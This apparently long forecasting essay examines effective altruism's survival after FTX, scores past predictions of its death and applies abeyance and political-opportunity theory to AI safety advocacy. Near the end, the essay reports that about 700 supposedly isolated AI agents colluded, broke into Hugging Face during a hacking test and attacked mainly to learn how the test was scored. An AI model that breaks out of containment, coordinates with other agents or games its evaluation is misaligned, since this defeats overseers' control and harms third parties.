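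The best-known example is Alcoholics Anonymous, whose founders both came out of Buchman's Oxford Group. But it dates from 1935, before the Hitler interview and before the group became Moral Re-Armament, so it began as a branch of a movement that was still popular. It survived because it had its own members and purpose when the Oxford Group declined. It also kept only part of Buchman's project, since it helps people stop drinking but doesn't share his aim of remaking nations.

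The Saint-Simonians preached the development of industry, and after their movement broke up, some of them helped to run the banks and railways that industry needed. General Semantics left mostly ideas. A commenter on Sempere's post said that Albert Ellis and Eric Berne, who each founded a school of psychotherapy, had both studied it. Sempere had suggested instead that later thinkers kept rediscovering its insights independently, which would mean the ideas spread without the movement.

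JWS left out the Chartists, British campaigners for political reform, because they were a mass movement without a comparable scandal. The movement faded after a failed demonstration in 1848. Parliament eventually adopted five of its six demands, though JWS was unsure how much credit the Chartists deserve.

The number of these examples means little because they are so easy to find. Almost any movement has an heir if a borrowed idea or a former member in a good job counts as one. Continued spending is a stricter test, and the Saint-Simonians come closest to meeting it because banks and railways had income that did not depend on the movement. Most AI safety groups have no such income, so they need either a funder that will outlast EA or new funders.

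New funders would not count towards Question A, which covers only the grants of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds.

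## Scoring the predictions that effective altruism would die after FTX

Other movements give only a rough base rate for EA, but people have been predicting the death or revival of EA itself for years. Many of those predictions are old enough to score by December 2026, four years after FTX went bankrupt. Their mistakes show which kinds of evidence a forecaster should distrust.

Few of the predictions included a date or a way to measure whether they had come true. Where there was no deadline, four years is a generous amount of time to allow for the movement to die. It also helps to check separately whether people still use the name, whether the movement's organizations still operate, and whether the AI safety work continues, because a prediction can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

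### Predictions made before the collapse

Effective altruists worried about their movement's collapse long before FTX failed in November 2022. Half of the 16 posts that the Effective Altruism Forum lists under "movement collapse" were written before that month, so such worries are weak evidence that a collapse is near.

Rebecca Baron (2019), in *Movement Collapse Scenarios*, asked readers to imagine that it was 2024 and EA no longer existed or no longer did productive work. She described four ways this could happen gradually. In sequestration, leaders focus only on the most promising members, everyone else leaves, and the leaders lose recruits and outside criticism. In attrition, people burn out or drift away faster than newcomers replace them. In dilution, newcomers who don't understand EA's ideas join in such numbers that the name means very little. In distraction, the community thrives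 but puts its effort into things that do no good, such as gossip or research that never affects a decision.

EA still existed in 2024, and attrition was the closest match. Engagement with CEA's programs had fallen for two years. Giving What We Can (GWWC) reported that its pledges grew about 40 percent more slowly in 2023–24 than before, partly because growth had slowed across the movement. Baron had thought that under attrition, work like Open Philanthropy's could continue if EA kept "a billionaire or two", but that EA's capacity would be greatly reduced. EA did keep Tuna and Moskovitz, and its capacity to fund AI safety has grown several times over.

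Distraction is much harder to score, because attendance and grant totals could rise in a distracted movement as well as in a healthy one. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) made a related accusation in November, that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If applied to all EA money, that claim is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell's recommendations. It has more force against AI safety grants, because nobody can count the catastrophes they have prevented.

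Baron offered her scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. She made her clearest prediction in the comments, after a reader asked about sudden shocks such as a fraud at CEA, Open Philanthropy or GiveWell. She replied that a scandal involving one organization or prominent person would not be enough to dissolve EA, though it could reduce trust, kill that organization and make some people leave. All of that happened after FTX collapsed. She thought a scandal across several organizations would be much more dangerous, and FTX came fairly close to being one. Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* notes that MacAskill, who co-founded both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, also helped run Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

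*Ways in which EA could fail* (Michel, 2022) came closer to predicting FTX's collapse. Posted on 24 October 2022, it listed about twenty possible causes of failure, including a crash in cryptocurrency or the stock market that destroyed the wealth of Bankman-Fried and other top donors. On 11 November, the day FTX went bankrupt, Michel added that this had "aged annoyingly well" and that the loss of money would probably hurt EA's reputation too, which it did. But Michel was thinking of a market crash, not a fraud, and a list of twenty dangers without probabilities has a good chance of including whatever happens next. Michel also defined failure as doing perhaps 30 percent less good than EA could have done on some other path, a shortfall nobody can observe.

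One older forecast did include a probability. *Will the 'Effective Altruism' movement continue to grow through 2020?* (2018), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, drew 129 participants, who put the chance at 40 percent. It resolved as no, for a Brier score of 0.16. Metaculus' own scoring rated the crowd worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, so the crowd must have leaned towards yes earlier. Even the correct answer would have been a very poor guide to the following two years, when EA had its biggest boom.

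### Obituaries and reassurances after November 2022

In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy said that none of the money it directed was exposed to FTX. It said it would have to be more selective about longtermist grants, because more projects would now need its money, but it still expected such projects to grow in impact and output. Nobody has measured their impact well enough to score that part of the prediction, but the funding did grow. The prediction was more informative than an outsider's guess because it was partly a statement of intent by people with influence over the money.

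Outsiders could have known much of this too. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reported that Good Ventures had disbursed about $2 billion since 2011 and was giving away about $200 million a year. Good Ventures was still operating after FTX collapsed, and it had a much longer record of grants than the Future Fund.

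The best-known prediction of EA's death came a year after FTX collapsed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back, which some commentators saw as a defeat for EA. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, said the failure would "put the nail in the coffin of the EA movement", according to All-In Predictions (2025), an automated tracker of forecasts from the podcast *All-In*. The tracker scored this as a prediction that EA would stop being a significant, credible force in technology and philanthropy, and marked it wrong. Sacks himself seems to have decided later that EA was still influential. By November 2026 he was advising Trump, and the Khaleej Times reported his view that groups tied to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation.

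Two questions on the prediction market Manifold were more carefully worded, although hostile press coverage in December 2023 prompted both. A yes on *Will effective altruism rebrand in 2024?* required a coordinated change of name by largely the same people, working on more than 90 percent of the same issues. A yes on *Will effective altruism splinter in 2024?* required a breakaway group with at least 100 self-described members. Both resolved as no. These are the most precise predictions about EA's name and unity, but they covered only one year, and neither would have counted people who quietly stopped using the label.

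Almost a year after the bankruptcy, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) gathered figures on donations, pledges, newsletter subscriptions, web traffic and conferences, along with surveys of attitudes. This was far more evidence than most declarations that the movement was dead relied on.

Some of the essays about EA's decline hardly made predictions. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, by one of the first people to take the Giving What We Can pledge, argues that EA lost its humility and turned from global poverty to longtermism and AGI. It names GiveWell as perhaps the only EA organization that has not declined. A reader could agree with all of this and still expect EA to grow, because the essay is about the movement's standards, not its size. The essay also predicts that MacAskill's work on preparing for AGI will waste as much time and money as longtermism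 did, but scoring that would require agreement on what counts as waste.

JWS, whose five historical cases gave one of the base rates for recovery, made a more careful forecast of decline in May 2025. JWS thought the most likely outcome was "gradual evaporation", in which EA's institutions would outlast people's use of its name but slowly lose influence, money and members. Another movement, perhaps a general one against AI, might take EA's place.

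JWS's prediction about EA's institutions looks wrong so far. CEA's engagement figures rose in 2025, AI grants have multiplied, and EA has enough influence for the White House to attack it. The prediction about the name has more support, because many people already called themselves merely "adjacent" to EA. But JWS expected a long process, and 19 months is too short to rule it out.

### Predictions of a revival

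Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, predicted in March 2026 that EA's flag would "fly high and proud in the next few years". He expected new projects, greater ambition and general recognition that the EA community was responsible for them. His main reasons were the wealth of Anthropic's founders and his belief that the best people in EA still want to be known as effective altruists. He was looking for a co-founder for a project to revive in-person EA communities, so he had a reason to sound optimistic. He acknowledged that the situation resembled 2022, when people worried about a crypto bubble as they now worry about an AI bubble.

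His readers disagreed about whether the recovery was real. One suggested that EA had suited a social context that no longer exists. Another, who works outside AI safety, said that the community had become less useful to people like them since 2022 and that funding for other causes had dried up. A third replied that Founders Pledge had moved $25 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $140 million in 2024. The second reader then conceded that they had overstated the loss of funding. Their point about usefulness still stands, because funding for a cause can grow while the people who work on it lose interest in the movement.

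By autumn 2026, even unfriendly writers wrote about EA as a living movement. The New Republic reported in October that it had faded only briefly after FTX and was back in the news because of its feud with the Trump administration. Protos wrote that it had "chugged on" despite heavy criticism. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) predicted that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring EA billions of dollars, and called this a reason to worry. None of these writers wanted to flatter EA, so in that respect their accounts are better evidence of its survival than CEA's. But critics have a reason to exaggerate the power of what they oppose, and much of the coverage was a response to the administration's attacks.

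### The scores

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2018–19 | 40% chance that EA keeps growing through 2020 | End of 2020 | It did not |
| Baron, 2019 | A single scandal would not dissolve EA | None | Right |
| Michel, October 2022 | Bankman-Fried's wealth could collapse | None | Happened within three weeks, but Michel gave no probability |
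| Open Philanthropy, November 2022 | Longtermist projects will still grow | None | Right about funding; impact unknown |
| Sacks, after the OpenAI dispute of November 2023 | EA is finished | None | Wrong |
| JWS, May 2025 | EA will gradually evaporate | None | Wrong so far about money and members; open on the name |
| Reardon, March 2026 | EA's flag will fly high | "Next few years" | Open |
| Torres, September 2026 | Anthropic's listing will bring EA billions | None | Open |

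On the name, the obituaries were partly right. People still use it, but some avoid it, and it remains an easy target for politicians.

The predictions were wrong about the largest organizations and right about some others. CEA and GiveWell have grown. The Future Fund is gone, Effective Ventures has been winding down, and All-In Predictions also lists the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. FTX is still doing damage in 2026. In September the grantmaking charity Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research and left prison in January. In response, CEA refused Manifund a platform at its events, and Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* reported that Manifund's chief executive was wondering whether the hire could force it to close.

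On the AI work, anyone who expected it to end with the movement's reputation was completely wrong, as the growth in grants shows.

### Predictions that are still open

One of Metaculus' three unresolved questions about EA, *Will there be another donor on the scale of 2020 Good Ventures* (2021), covers 2026 and resolves on 1 January 2027. Forecasters put the probability at 40 percent. Forecasting closed in May, almost six months before Anthropic's listing, and it is unclear whether a pledge that the founders can revoke would count.

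Metaculus' *Will the total interest in Effective Altruism on Google Trends in 2030* (2018) gives a 79 percent probability that search interest will be at least a fifth of its 2017 level. That threshold is low, and searches by people who have read an attack on EA will count toward it. The remaining question gives an 85 percent probability that at least 90 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money will follow EA principles in 2031. This question has the same target year as Question A, but it could resolve yes even if Open Philanthropy had stopped making AI grants.

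*Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* makes the boldest open forecast, that funding for EA causes in 2028 is less likely to be below twice its 2025 level than above eight times that level. If funding is as likely to be under half the central estimate as over double it, that estimate must be above four times the 2025 level, because two is half of four and eight is double. The forecast will be hard to score, since a result between two and eight times the 2025 level wouldn't count for or against it. *Predictable Updating* also warns that much depends on a few donors.

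### What the mistakes have in common

The pessimists were right that effective altruism would decline in 2023 and 2024, but they overestimated by how much. A forecast of two years of falling engagement would have scored well, but "EA is dying" is a different claim that needs much more evidence. Even the direction depended on the measure, since GWWC's new 10 percent pledges rose from about 600 in 2023 to 900 in 2024 while engagement with CEA was still falling.

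Many of these predictions also conflated EA's reputation with its budget. EA did lose a major donor in the scandal, but the fortune behind Good Ventures didn't depend on what the public thought of EA. If we read the "nail in the coffin" as a 90 percent chance that the movement's AI grants would be lower in 2026 than in 2023, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

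Departures by well-known people were similarly misleading. The press coverage behind the Manifold questions quoted people who had left EA because its focus had changed. Reporters write about a famous person leaving but not about an unknown student joining, so a forecaster who relies on the news will count most of the exits and miss almost all of the new members.

Most predictions of EA's death ignored how concentrated its funding was. That concentration happened to help, but it could just as easily have hurt if the fraud had been at the other large donor. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* warns that EA's two largest funders now both depend on the same volatile source of money. The right lesson from 2022 is to find out who pays for the work and what could stop them.

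The failed predictions of EA's death also shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence for its resilience. They were all about the same movement after the same scandal, so even a hundred of them would count as a single error. Their failure is a good reason to discount confident predictions of this kind, but it is only weak evidence that EA will survive its next crisis.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating one good year as a recovery. Robinson told AFP in November that "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at a single conference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recovering movement has a good year 80 percent of the time and a declining one 30 percent of the time. Someone who thought recovery and decline equally likely should raise the chance of recovery to 73 percent after one good year and 88 percent after two, if the second year is independent of the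 first. Growth in 2026 would not be fully independent of growth in 2025 if both came from the same push by CEA to expand its programs.

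## Judging how a movement survives hostile periods

Engagement with EA fell for two years after FTX and then recovered. The theory of abeyance, the quiet period that Christiansen allows for in the four-stage model, may explain how the movement held together in between. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) describes a movement that sustains itself in a hostile political and cultural environment and so connects one stage of mobilization to the next. It is difficult for a forecaster to recognize abeyance while it is happening and to judge how much of a movement's work it preserves.

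Verta Taylor introduced the idea in a 1989 study of the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s. *Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) explains that Taylor borrowed the term from Ephraim Mizruchi, who had used it for the ways societies contain dissidents to preserve social order. Taylor saw that the same containment can preserve dissent. When a mass movement loses its support, its most active members become isolated, and ordinary jobs and associations may have no room for them. A small organization can then give them a refuge, which keeps them from drifting apart or escalating the conflict.

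### The National Woman's Party after 1945

The National Woman's Party used civil disobedience and constant lobbying to help win American women the vote in 1920. It then campaigned to add an Equal Rights Amendment, written by its leader, Alice Paul, to the Constitution. Its membership fell from 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign to about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, when it counted only 200 members as active. A popular 1947 book called feminists severe neurotics and blamed them for society's problems.

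Taylor identified five features that help an organization last through a hostile period. The first, which she called temporality, is how long members stay. A few people who stay for decades help more than a larger group with high turnover. The party's core members had committed for life, some during the suffrage campaign. The second is purposive commitment, which means that members are attached enough to the group's goals and methods to continue when success looks unlikely. The party's members accepted years of isolation to pursue a single amendment.

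Exclusiveness, the third feature, was partly a choice. The leaders refused to let state branches expand the membership, although the resulting quarrels in 1947 and 1953 cost the party still more members. One member described the party as "an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement". Centralization provided stability and expertise, but critics complained in 1947 that Paul and her circle treated everyone else as "the commonfolk". The last feature is a culture that gives meaning to people who reject prevailing opinion. By Taylor's account, the party was the only group that still called itself feminist. According to the University of Washington, Alva Belmont, a wealthy supporter, had donated its headquarters in Washington.

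*The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (Kaftan 2020) lists three things an organization in abeyance can pass on, which are activist networks, a repertoire of goals and tactics, and a collective identity. The party passed on all three. The National Organization for Women was founded in 1966, and four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose were party members. The new movement took up the Equal Rights Amendment, and its lobbyists met at the party's headquarters in the 1970s. Paul, whose manner had caused so many quarrels, became a symbol of feminist commitment.

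Surviving this way left the movement very narrow. Rupp and Taylor (1987), in *Survival in the Doldrums*, called it "elite-sustained". It was socially uniform, often highly conservative, and remote from Black, labor and socialist movements, so it could not mount a broad campaign for women's rights.

Taylor derived her five features from a movement she already knew had revived. The technocracy movement has also kept a small organization going for about ninety years, but without reviving. The features may therefore explain how a group survives without predicting whether it will revive.

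### What carried effective altruism through 2023–24

EA had counterparts to much of this. CEA kept running its conferences and the EA Forum, Trajan House in Oxford gave people a shared office, and Giving What We Can's pledges tied members to the movement by committing them to donate part of their income. Steady funding from Tuna and Moskovitz supported both the EA community and AI safety work.

Two of Taylor's features, selectivity and centralization, are easy to find in EA. EA Global's admission rules limited who could attend, although anyone could read the Forum or subscribe to the newsletter. One organization ran most of the movement's shared institutions, and one funder paid for a large part of its work. This centralization brought stability, but it also meant that a single appointment could have changed the direction of the whole movement while CEA was looking for a chief executive.

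Commitment is harder to judge. The women who stayed in Paul's party gained very little by staying, whereas a salaried AI safety researcher could stay in the field without much personal sacrifice. Pledges are a better test, and new 10 percent pledges rose in 2024. There is no good figure for temporality, but CEA could supply one by publishing the share of its 2022 conference attendees who were still taking part in 2024.

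EA was weakest on culture. Paul's followers kept an unpopular name, while many effective altruists began calling themselves "adjacent" to EA. Reardon blames most of the damage to the movement's reputation on members who were too ashamed to answer its critics. By early 2026, Zach and Oscar thought morale was much better than in 2023 and 2024, and they saw fewer people benefiting from EA's reputation without helping to defend it.

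The comparison is also loose because EA's trouble began inside the movement, while Taylor had in mind groups facing a political climate that had turned against them. Holland and Cable, whose 2002 study Kaftan discusses, objected that Taylor's account puts too much weight on outside conditions. They followed a local campaign group in Knoxville, Tennessee, through two cycles of abeyance and resurgence, and found that its ability to mobilize depended on how it was organized internally. EA in 2023–24 resembles the Knoxville group in this respect more than Paul's party. The federal government's hostility in autumn 2026 is closer to the conditions Taylor described, so EA's recovery from FTX is only partial evidence that it could withstand such hostility.

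The scale of the losses also differs. By 1952 the National Woman's Party had lost about 98 percent of its peak membership, while CEA describes its losses as moderate. This matters for Question A because a movement can survive abeyance with a tiny fraction of its former resources. If EA's commitment to AI safety shrank that far, its grants in 2031 would be below their 2026 level, even if the remaining members rebuilt everything in the 2040s.

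### Depending on one couple

Taylor's five features do not include money, although the National Woman's Party relied more on legacies and wealthy supporters than on members' dues. Legacies have an advantage over money from living donors such as Tuna and Moskovitz, who can still change their minds.

If they withdrew, Question A would almost certainly resolve as no, because the AI fund at EA Funds is tiny by comparison. AI safety groups would run out of money at different times. A group with a two-year grant from 2026 could pay its staff into 2028, while one whose grant was about to expire might have to close within months. Other funders could choose to rescue some of them.

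The movement's shared institutions would be in trouble too. CEA's operations cost $21.8 million in 2025. The Animal Welfare Fund, which Zach and Oscar present as proof that EA Funds can raise money, brought in $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. If smaller donors gave CEA the same amount, it would still cover less than half of its costs. CEA would probably have to cut conferences and support for local groups when people losing their jobs needed them most.

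Relying on a single donor is risky even if that donor is very reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that any large donor has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing for good in a given year. Over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, so a movement with only one donor has that chance of losing all its funding. With five equal donors who decide independently, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing more than half the money falls to 8 percent. Real donors are less independent than this, particularly if their fortunes all depend on technology shares. Zach and Oscar cite overdependence on a single funder as one reason to raise money elsewhere, but new donors from the AI industry would reduce the risk less than the same number of independent donors would.

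### Missed openings

Sawyers and Meyer argued in 1999 that activists who go into abeyance, withdrawing until the political climate improves, miss chances to influence policy. A political system is rarely open or closed to everyone, and a generally hostile government may still be receptive on one issue. The ANU School of Politics & International Relations' *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, an outline of an Australian research project, reports their suggestion that women's groups could have mobilized successfully if they had chosen differently. Sawyers and Meyer also asked whether the conservative climate of the 1980s made the American women's movement less visible, or whether the movement helped create that climate by going quiet.

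The National Woman's Party never stopped lobbying, and its members played a crucial role in securing President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and the ban on sex discrimination in employment in 1964. A movement can also be gaining influence when it is less visible. In 1976, members of Australia's Women's Electoral Lobby complained that the media thought the movement was over because women were no longer marching with placards, when in many places its influence on policy was just beginning. But the outline that records this complaint also reports that feminist gains inside the Australian government proved precarious once there was no visible movement outside it.

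Effective altruists working on AI distanced themselves from the EA name far more than they withdrew from policy. Reardon describes how a professional AI safety field could present itself as an ordinary interest group and recruit people who had no interest in EA's philosophy. That made it easier to keep talking to officials, so the objection is fairly weak against the AI work. It is stronger against EA itself, which had few people to speak for it, as CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee.

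### Did people wait or move on?

Paul Bagguley, who studied British feminism in 2002, doubted that the term "abeyance" always fit. A movement that looks dormant may have turned into something else, as when feminists' values became a permanent part of services such as domestic violence refuges. He also thought Taylor's account suited formal organizations better than loose networks, which risk ceasing to exist altogether.

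Much of what happened in EA fits his first point. Reardon thinks EA was already becoming more professional and coming to see AI as the most important issue before FTX collapsed. In his account, the collapse then turned the AI safety field from an experiment into the "only lifeboat in a storm", and nearly everyone left EA. Reardon has a project to promote, which is a reason for caution, but the reader who had found EA less useful since 2022 gave a concrete example of the change. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research used to fund dozens of doctoral students from many fields, who spent a month together in Oxford. Its successor, Forethought, concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI, and its own employees seem to do most of the research. This reader had neither waited for EA to recover nor moved to AI safety.

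Johsua offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. Taylor left it unclear whether the abeyance structure is the dormant organization itself or the other places where its activists spend hostile periods. France's Revolutionary Communist League, a far-left party, grew quickly in May 1968 and lost much of its base in the 1980s. Many of its members put their energy into trade unions and campaigning associations, which kept their ideas, skills and contacts in use until the party began to recover in 1995. On this reading, AI safety organizations could have sustained effective altruists through a hostile period as well as employing them.

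They seem to have preserved only some of what Taylor had in mind. The networks and the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe survived. The identity fared worse, because an employer that doesn't ask for a pledge or an interest in other causes has no reason to pass it on. The French activists still had a party to return to, and EA's equivalent is CEA and its local groups. Reardon believes the best people in AI safety would turn to animal welfare the next day if the danger from AI disappeared, but nobody has been able to test this.

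Bagguley's description therefore fits the AI commitment better than abeyance does, because most of the work continued in another form. Abeyance is the better description of the rest of the movement. The distinction also affects Question B, on the share of EA Survey respondents who give AI the top rating. People who stop thinking of themselves as effective altruists are less likely to answer the survey, so that share could fall because AI's strongest supporters had left for AI safety jobs.

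Bagguley's own case suggests that a movement's change of form may not be final. Dean (2012) counts Bagguley's article among many gloomy accounts of British feminism after the 1970s, but notes that public discussion of it intensified from around 2008. Some people welcomed a revival, while others said the new feminism was the wrong kind. A revival of EA could easily provoke the same argument.

### Telling dormancy from slow death

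Without agreed signs of dormancy, almost any quiet movement can be called dormant. Kaftan applies the term to Turkish feminism from 1935 to about 1960, when the main women's organization had dissolved and no effective one replaced it. Kaftan also applies it to the years since the 2010s, when many organizations have been active but have achieved little. The following signs would distinguish the two possibilities for EA if engagement fell again.

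| What to check | Dormancy | Slow death |
|---|---|---|
| People active before the fall | Most are still taking part three years later | Newcomers replace them, then leave too |
| CEA and the Forum | Could run on a reduced scale without their largest donor | Would close if that donor left |
| The name | Members use it even when it costs them something | Mostly critics and historians use it |
| People in AI safety jobs | Still give, attend events and answer the EA Survey | Keep the job and drop everything else |
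| Founders of new projects | Many met through EA | Few have any connection with it |

The first and fourth signs deserve the most weight because they concern the people who would have to restart the movement. The last sign appears too late to predict a revival, though it can confirm one.

None of these signs shows how long a quiet period will last. Turkey's first quiet period lasted about 25 years, and Kaftan says nobody can predict when the present one will end. If EA went dormant in 2027, it would have only four years to recover before the grants in Question A are counted.

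## Reading political openings for AI safety advocacy

A movement can go into abeyance under a hostile government and revive under a receptive one. Sociologists use the term **political opportunity structure** for the features of a political system that help or hinder a movement, such as open institutions, divided elites and available allies. For AI safety, these conditions changed repeatedly between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the American midterm elections of November 2026. A forecaster has to decide how much those changes will still matter in 2031.

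### What counts as an opening

The idea began as an explanation of why some American cities had more protest than others. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, Eisinger (1972) collected 120 protests against local government from six months of newspapers in 43 cities. He called a city open if its government gave different groups a chance of representation and responded to their demands. Protest was most common in cities that combined open and closed features. People in closed cities could achieve little by protesting, and people in open cities had easier ways to get what they wanted. In cities that were starting to open, people's expectations rose faster than the government met them.

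Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the civil rights movement applied the idea to change over time. McAdam argued, as Meyer summarizes in *Protest and Political Opportunities* (2004), that the collapse of the cotton economy, migration to Northern cities and a fall in lynchings made it safer for Black Americans to organize and made their votes more valuable to politicians.

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He asked how open each state was to demands and how capable it was of carrying out policy. By Meyer's account, the state's openness explained the campaigners' tactics, since they worked within open systems and confronted closed ones. Its capacity explained their influence. Sidney Tarrow later described opportunities as features of the political environment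 that encourage people to act by changing how likely they think they are to succeed.

McAdam proposed a list of four dimensions in 1996, which Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, quote before criticizing it:

1. **Access:** how open official institutions are to outsiders.
2. **Elite divisions:** whether the alliances among powerful people are stable or breaking up.
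3. **Allies:** whether the movement has supporters among those people.
4. **Repression:** whether the state is able and willing to suppress the movement. Goodwin and Jasper point out that ability and willingness can diverge. The US government has far more power to crush a strike than it had a century ago, but is less likely to send troops to do it.

### Structures and signals

In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) distinguished two ways a political opening can work. A structural change alters the rules or the balance of power, and can help a movement even if activists don't notice it. A signal, such as a sympathetic line in a president's speech, works by encouraging people to act.

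Meyer and Minkoff compared structures and signals using the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985, with three yearly outcomes: the number of protests, the number of new organizations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights. Spending tracked structures and was higher after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s, under Democratic presidents and in years with more protest. None of the signals predicted it. Signals did more to explain new organizations. Activists founded more of them after heavy media coverage, but fewer in years when the president's State of the Union address favoured civil rights. Meyer and Minkoff suggest that activists saw such a speech as a brief opening and chose to protest immediately instead of founding organizations, which takes longer.

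Some successes also reduced activity. Protest fell when federal funding for civil rights rose, possibly because people had more conventional ways to press their claims. These results come from one movement, and some of the models used nine variables to explain 31 years of data, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on any single coefficient. The results still support Meyer and Minkoff's advice to ask what an opportunity is *for*, because the same event can help with one outcome and hurt another. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, similarly found that the opportunities that mattered to anti-nuclear movements in 18 countries depended on the movement's goal. Ramos (2008), who studied Aboriginal mobilization in Canada, also asked whom an opportunity is for.

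### Can the concept explain anything?

Goodwin and Jasper thought the concept of political opportunity had problems whether researchers defined it broadly or narrowly. If an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, every movement had one by definition. If it is one of a short list of political conditions, the concept can't account for many actual movements. They cited a study of the campaign against US policy in Central America, which treated President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although his policies were the campaigners' grievance. They also doubted that the theory suited movements of people with full political rights, who don't need to wait for repression to ease. Most effective altruists have those rights.

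Tarrow (1999), in *Paradigm Warriors*, replied that his critics had attacked a caricature of his approach. He and his colleagues explained movements by social networks, familiar tactics and shared beliefs as well as political opportunities. But he agreed that a loose definition of opportunity lets a researcher call any political change an opportunity in hindsight.

Other researchers responded by measuring opportunities more carefully. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) tested the theory on fifty years of protest and found evidence that divided government created openings. But the sociologist Koopmans, reviewing such work, noted that the same condition, such as a left-wing government, sometimes encouraged protest in one study and discouraged it in another.

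Some of these contradictions arise because threats can also mobilize people, the subject of Almeida's *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (2019). Meyer's earlier research found that American anti-nuclear activists reached the most people when government policy was most hostile and they were least likely to change it. Shrinking chances to influence AI policy could therefore bring in donations.

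These objections are a good reason to set the coding rules in advance. A workable rule is to code a change as a structure if it would still constrain someone after the officials behind it lost interest, and as a signal otherwise.

### Openings and closings since 2022

| Event | Dimension | Direction | Kind | Did EA-linked groups gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | None directly | Opening | Signal | Yes, a much larger audience |
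| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Access | Opening | Signal, but it left a structure | Yes, access to officials |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Access, allies | Opening, then closing | Signal | Allies and experience, but no law |
| Federal reversal, 2025 | Access, allies | Closing | Mostly structure | No |
| State laws, 2025–26 | Access | Opening | Structure | Yes, on policy |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | None directly | Opening | Signal | Yes, as investigators |
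| Bills in Congress, 2026 | Allies, elite divisions | Opening | Signal until one passes | Not yet |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Access | Slight opening | Signal | No clear gain |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Access | Slight opening | Signal | Possibly, as auditors |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | Access, elite divisions | Opening | Structure | Probably, through access to committees |

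ChatGPT and the Hugging Face break-in did as much as any other event to put AI on the political agenda, but neither fits McAdam's list because both began as events in technology. This supports Goodwin and Jasper's criticism of narrow definitions, since a forecaster who watched only political institutions would have missed both.

ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so AI safety gained an audience while EA was losing its reputation. A year later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration was not binding, but Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, which has continued through a change of government under a slightly different name. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was already a partner of the British taskforce that became the institute.

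The same center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The vetoed bill may have helped SB 53 become law.

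In Washington, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share the results of some safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, so this apparently structural opening lasted about 15 months. The US AI Safety Institute survived, but WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says it has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Part of the opening remained in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which showed how divided Republicans were.

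State laws are the clearest structural gains. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that laws in California, New York, Illinois and other states will keep setting the standard companies must meet. The administration can still challenge these laws in court. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the Justice Department keeps its AI Litigation Task Force, which exists for that purpose.

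### The events of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Redwood Research, which has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, also investigated, so effective altruism had already funded expertise that became useful after the attack.

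A break-in can give legislators a reason to change the rules. By November, according to National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders had asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Bipartisan bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Lori Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when their systems do things that would be unlawful for a person. So far these are only signals of a political opening, because the bills won't constrain anyone unless they pass.

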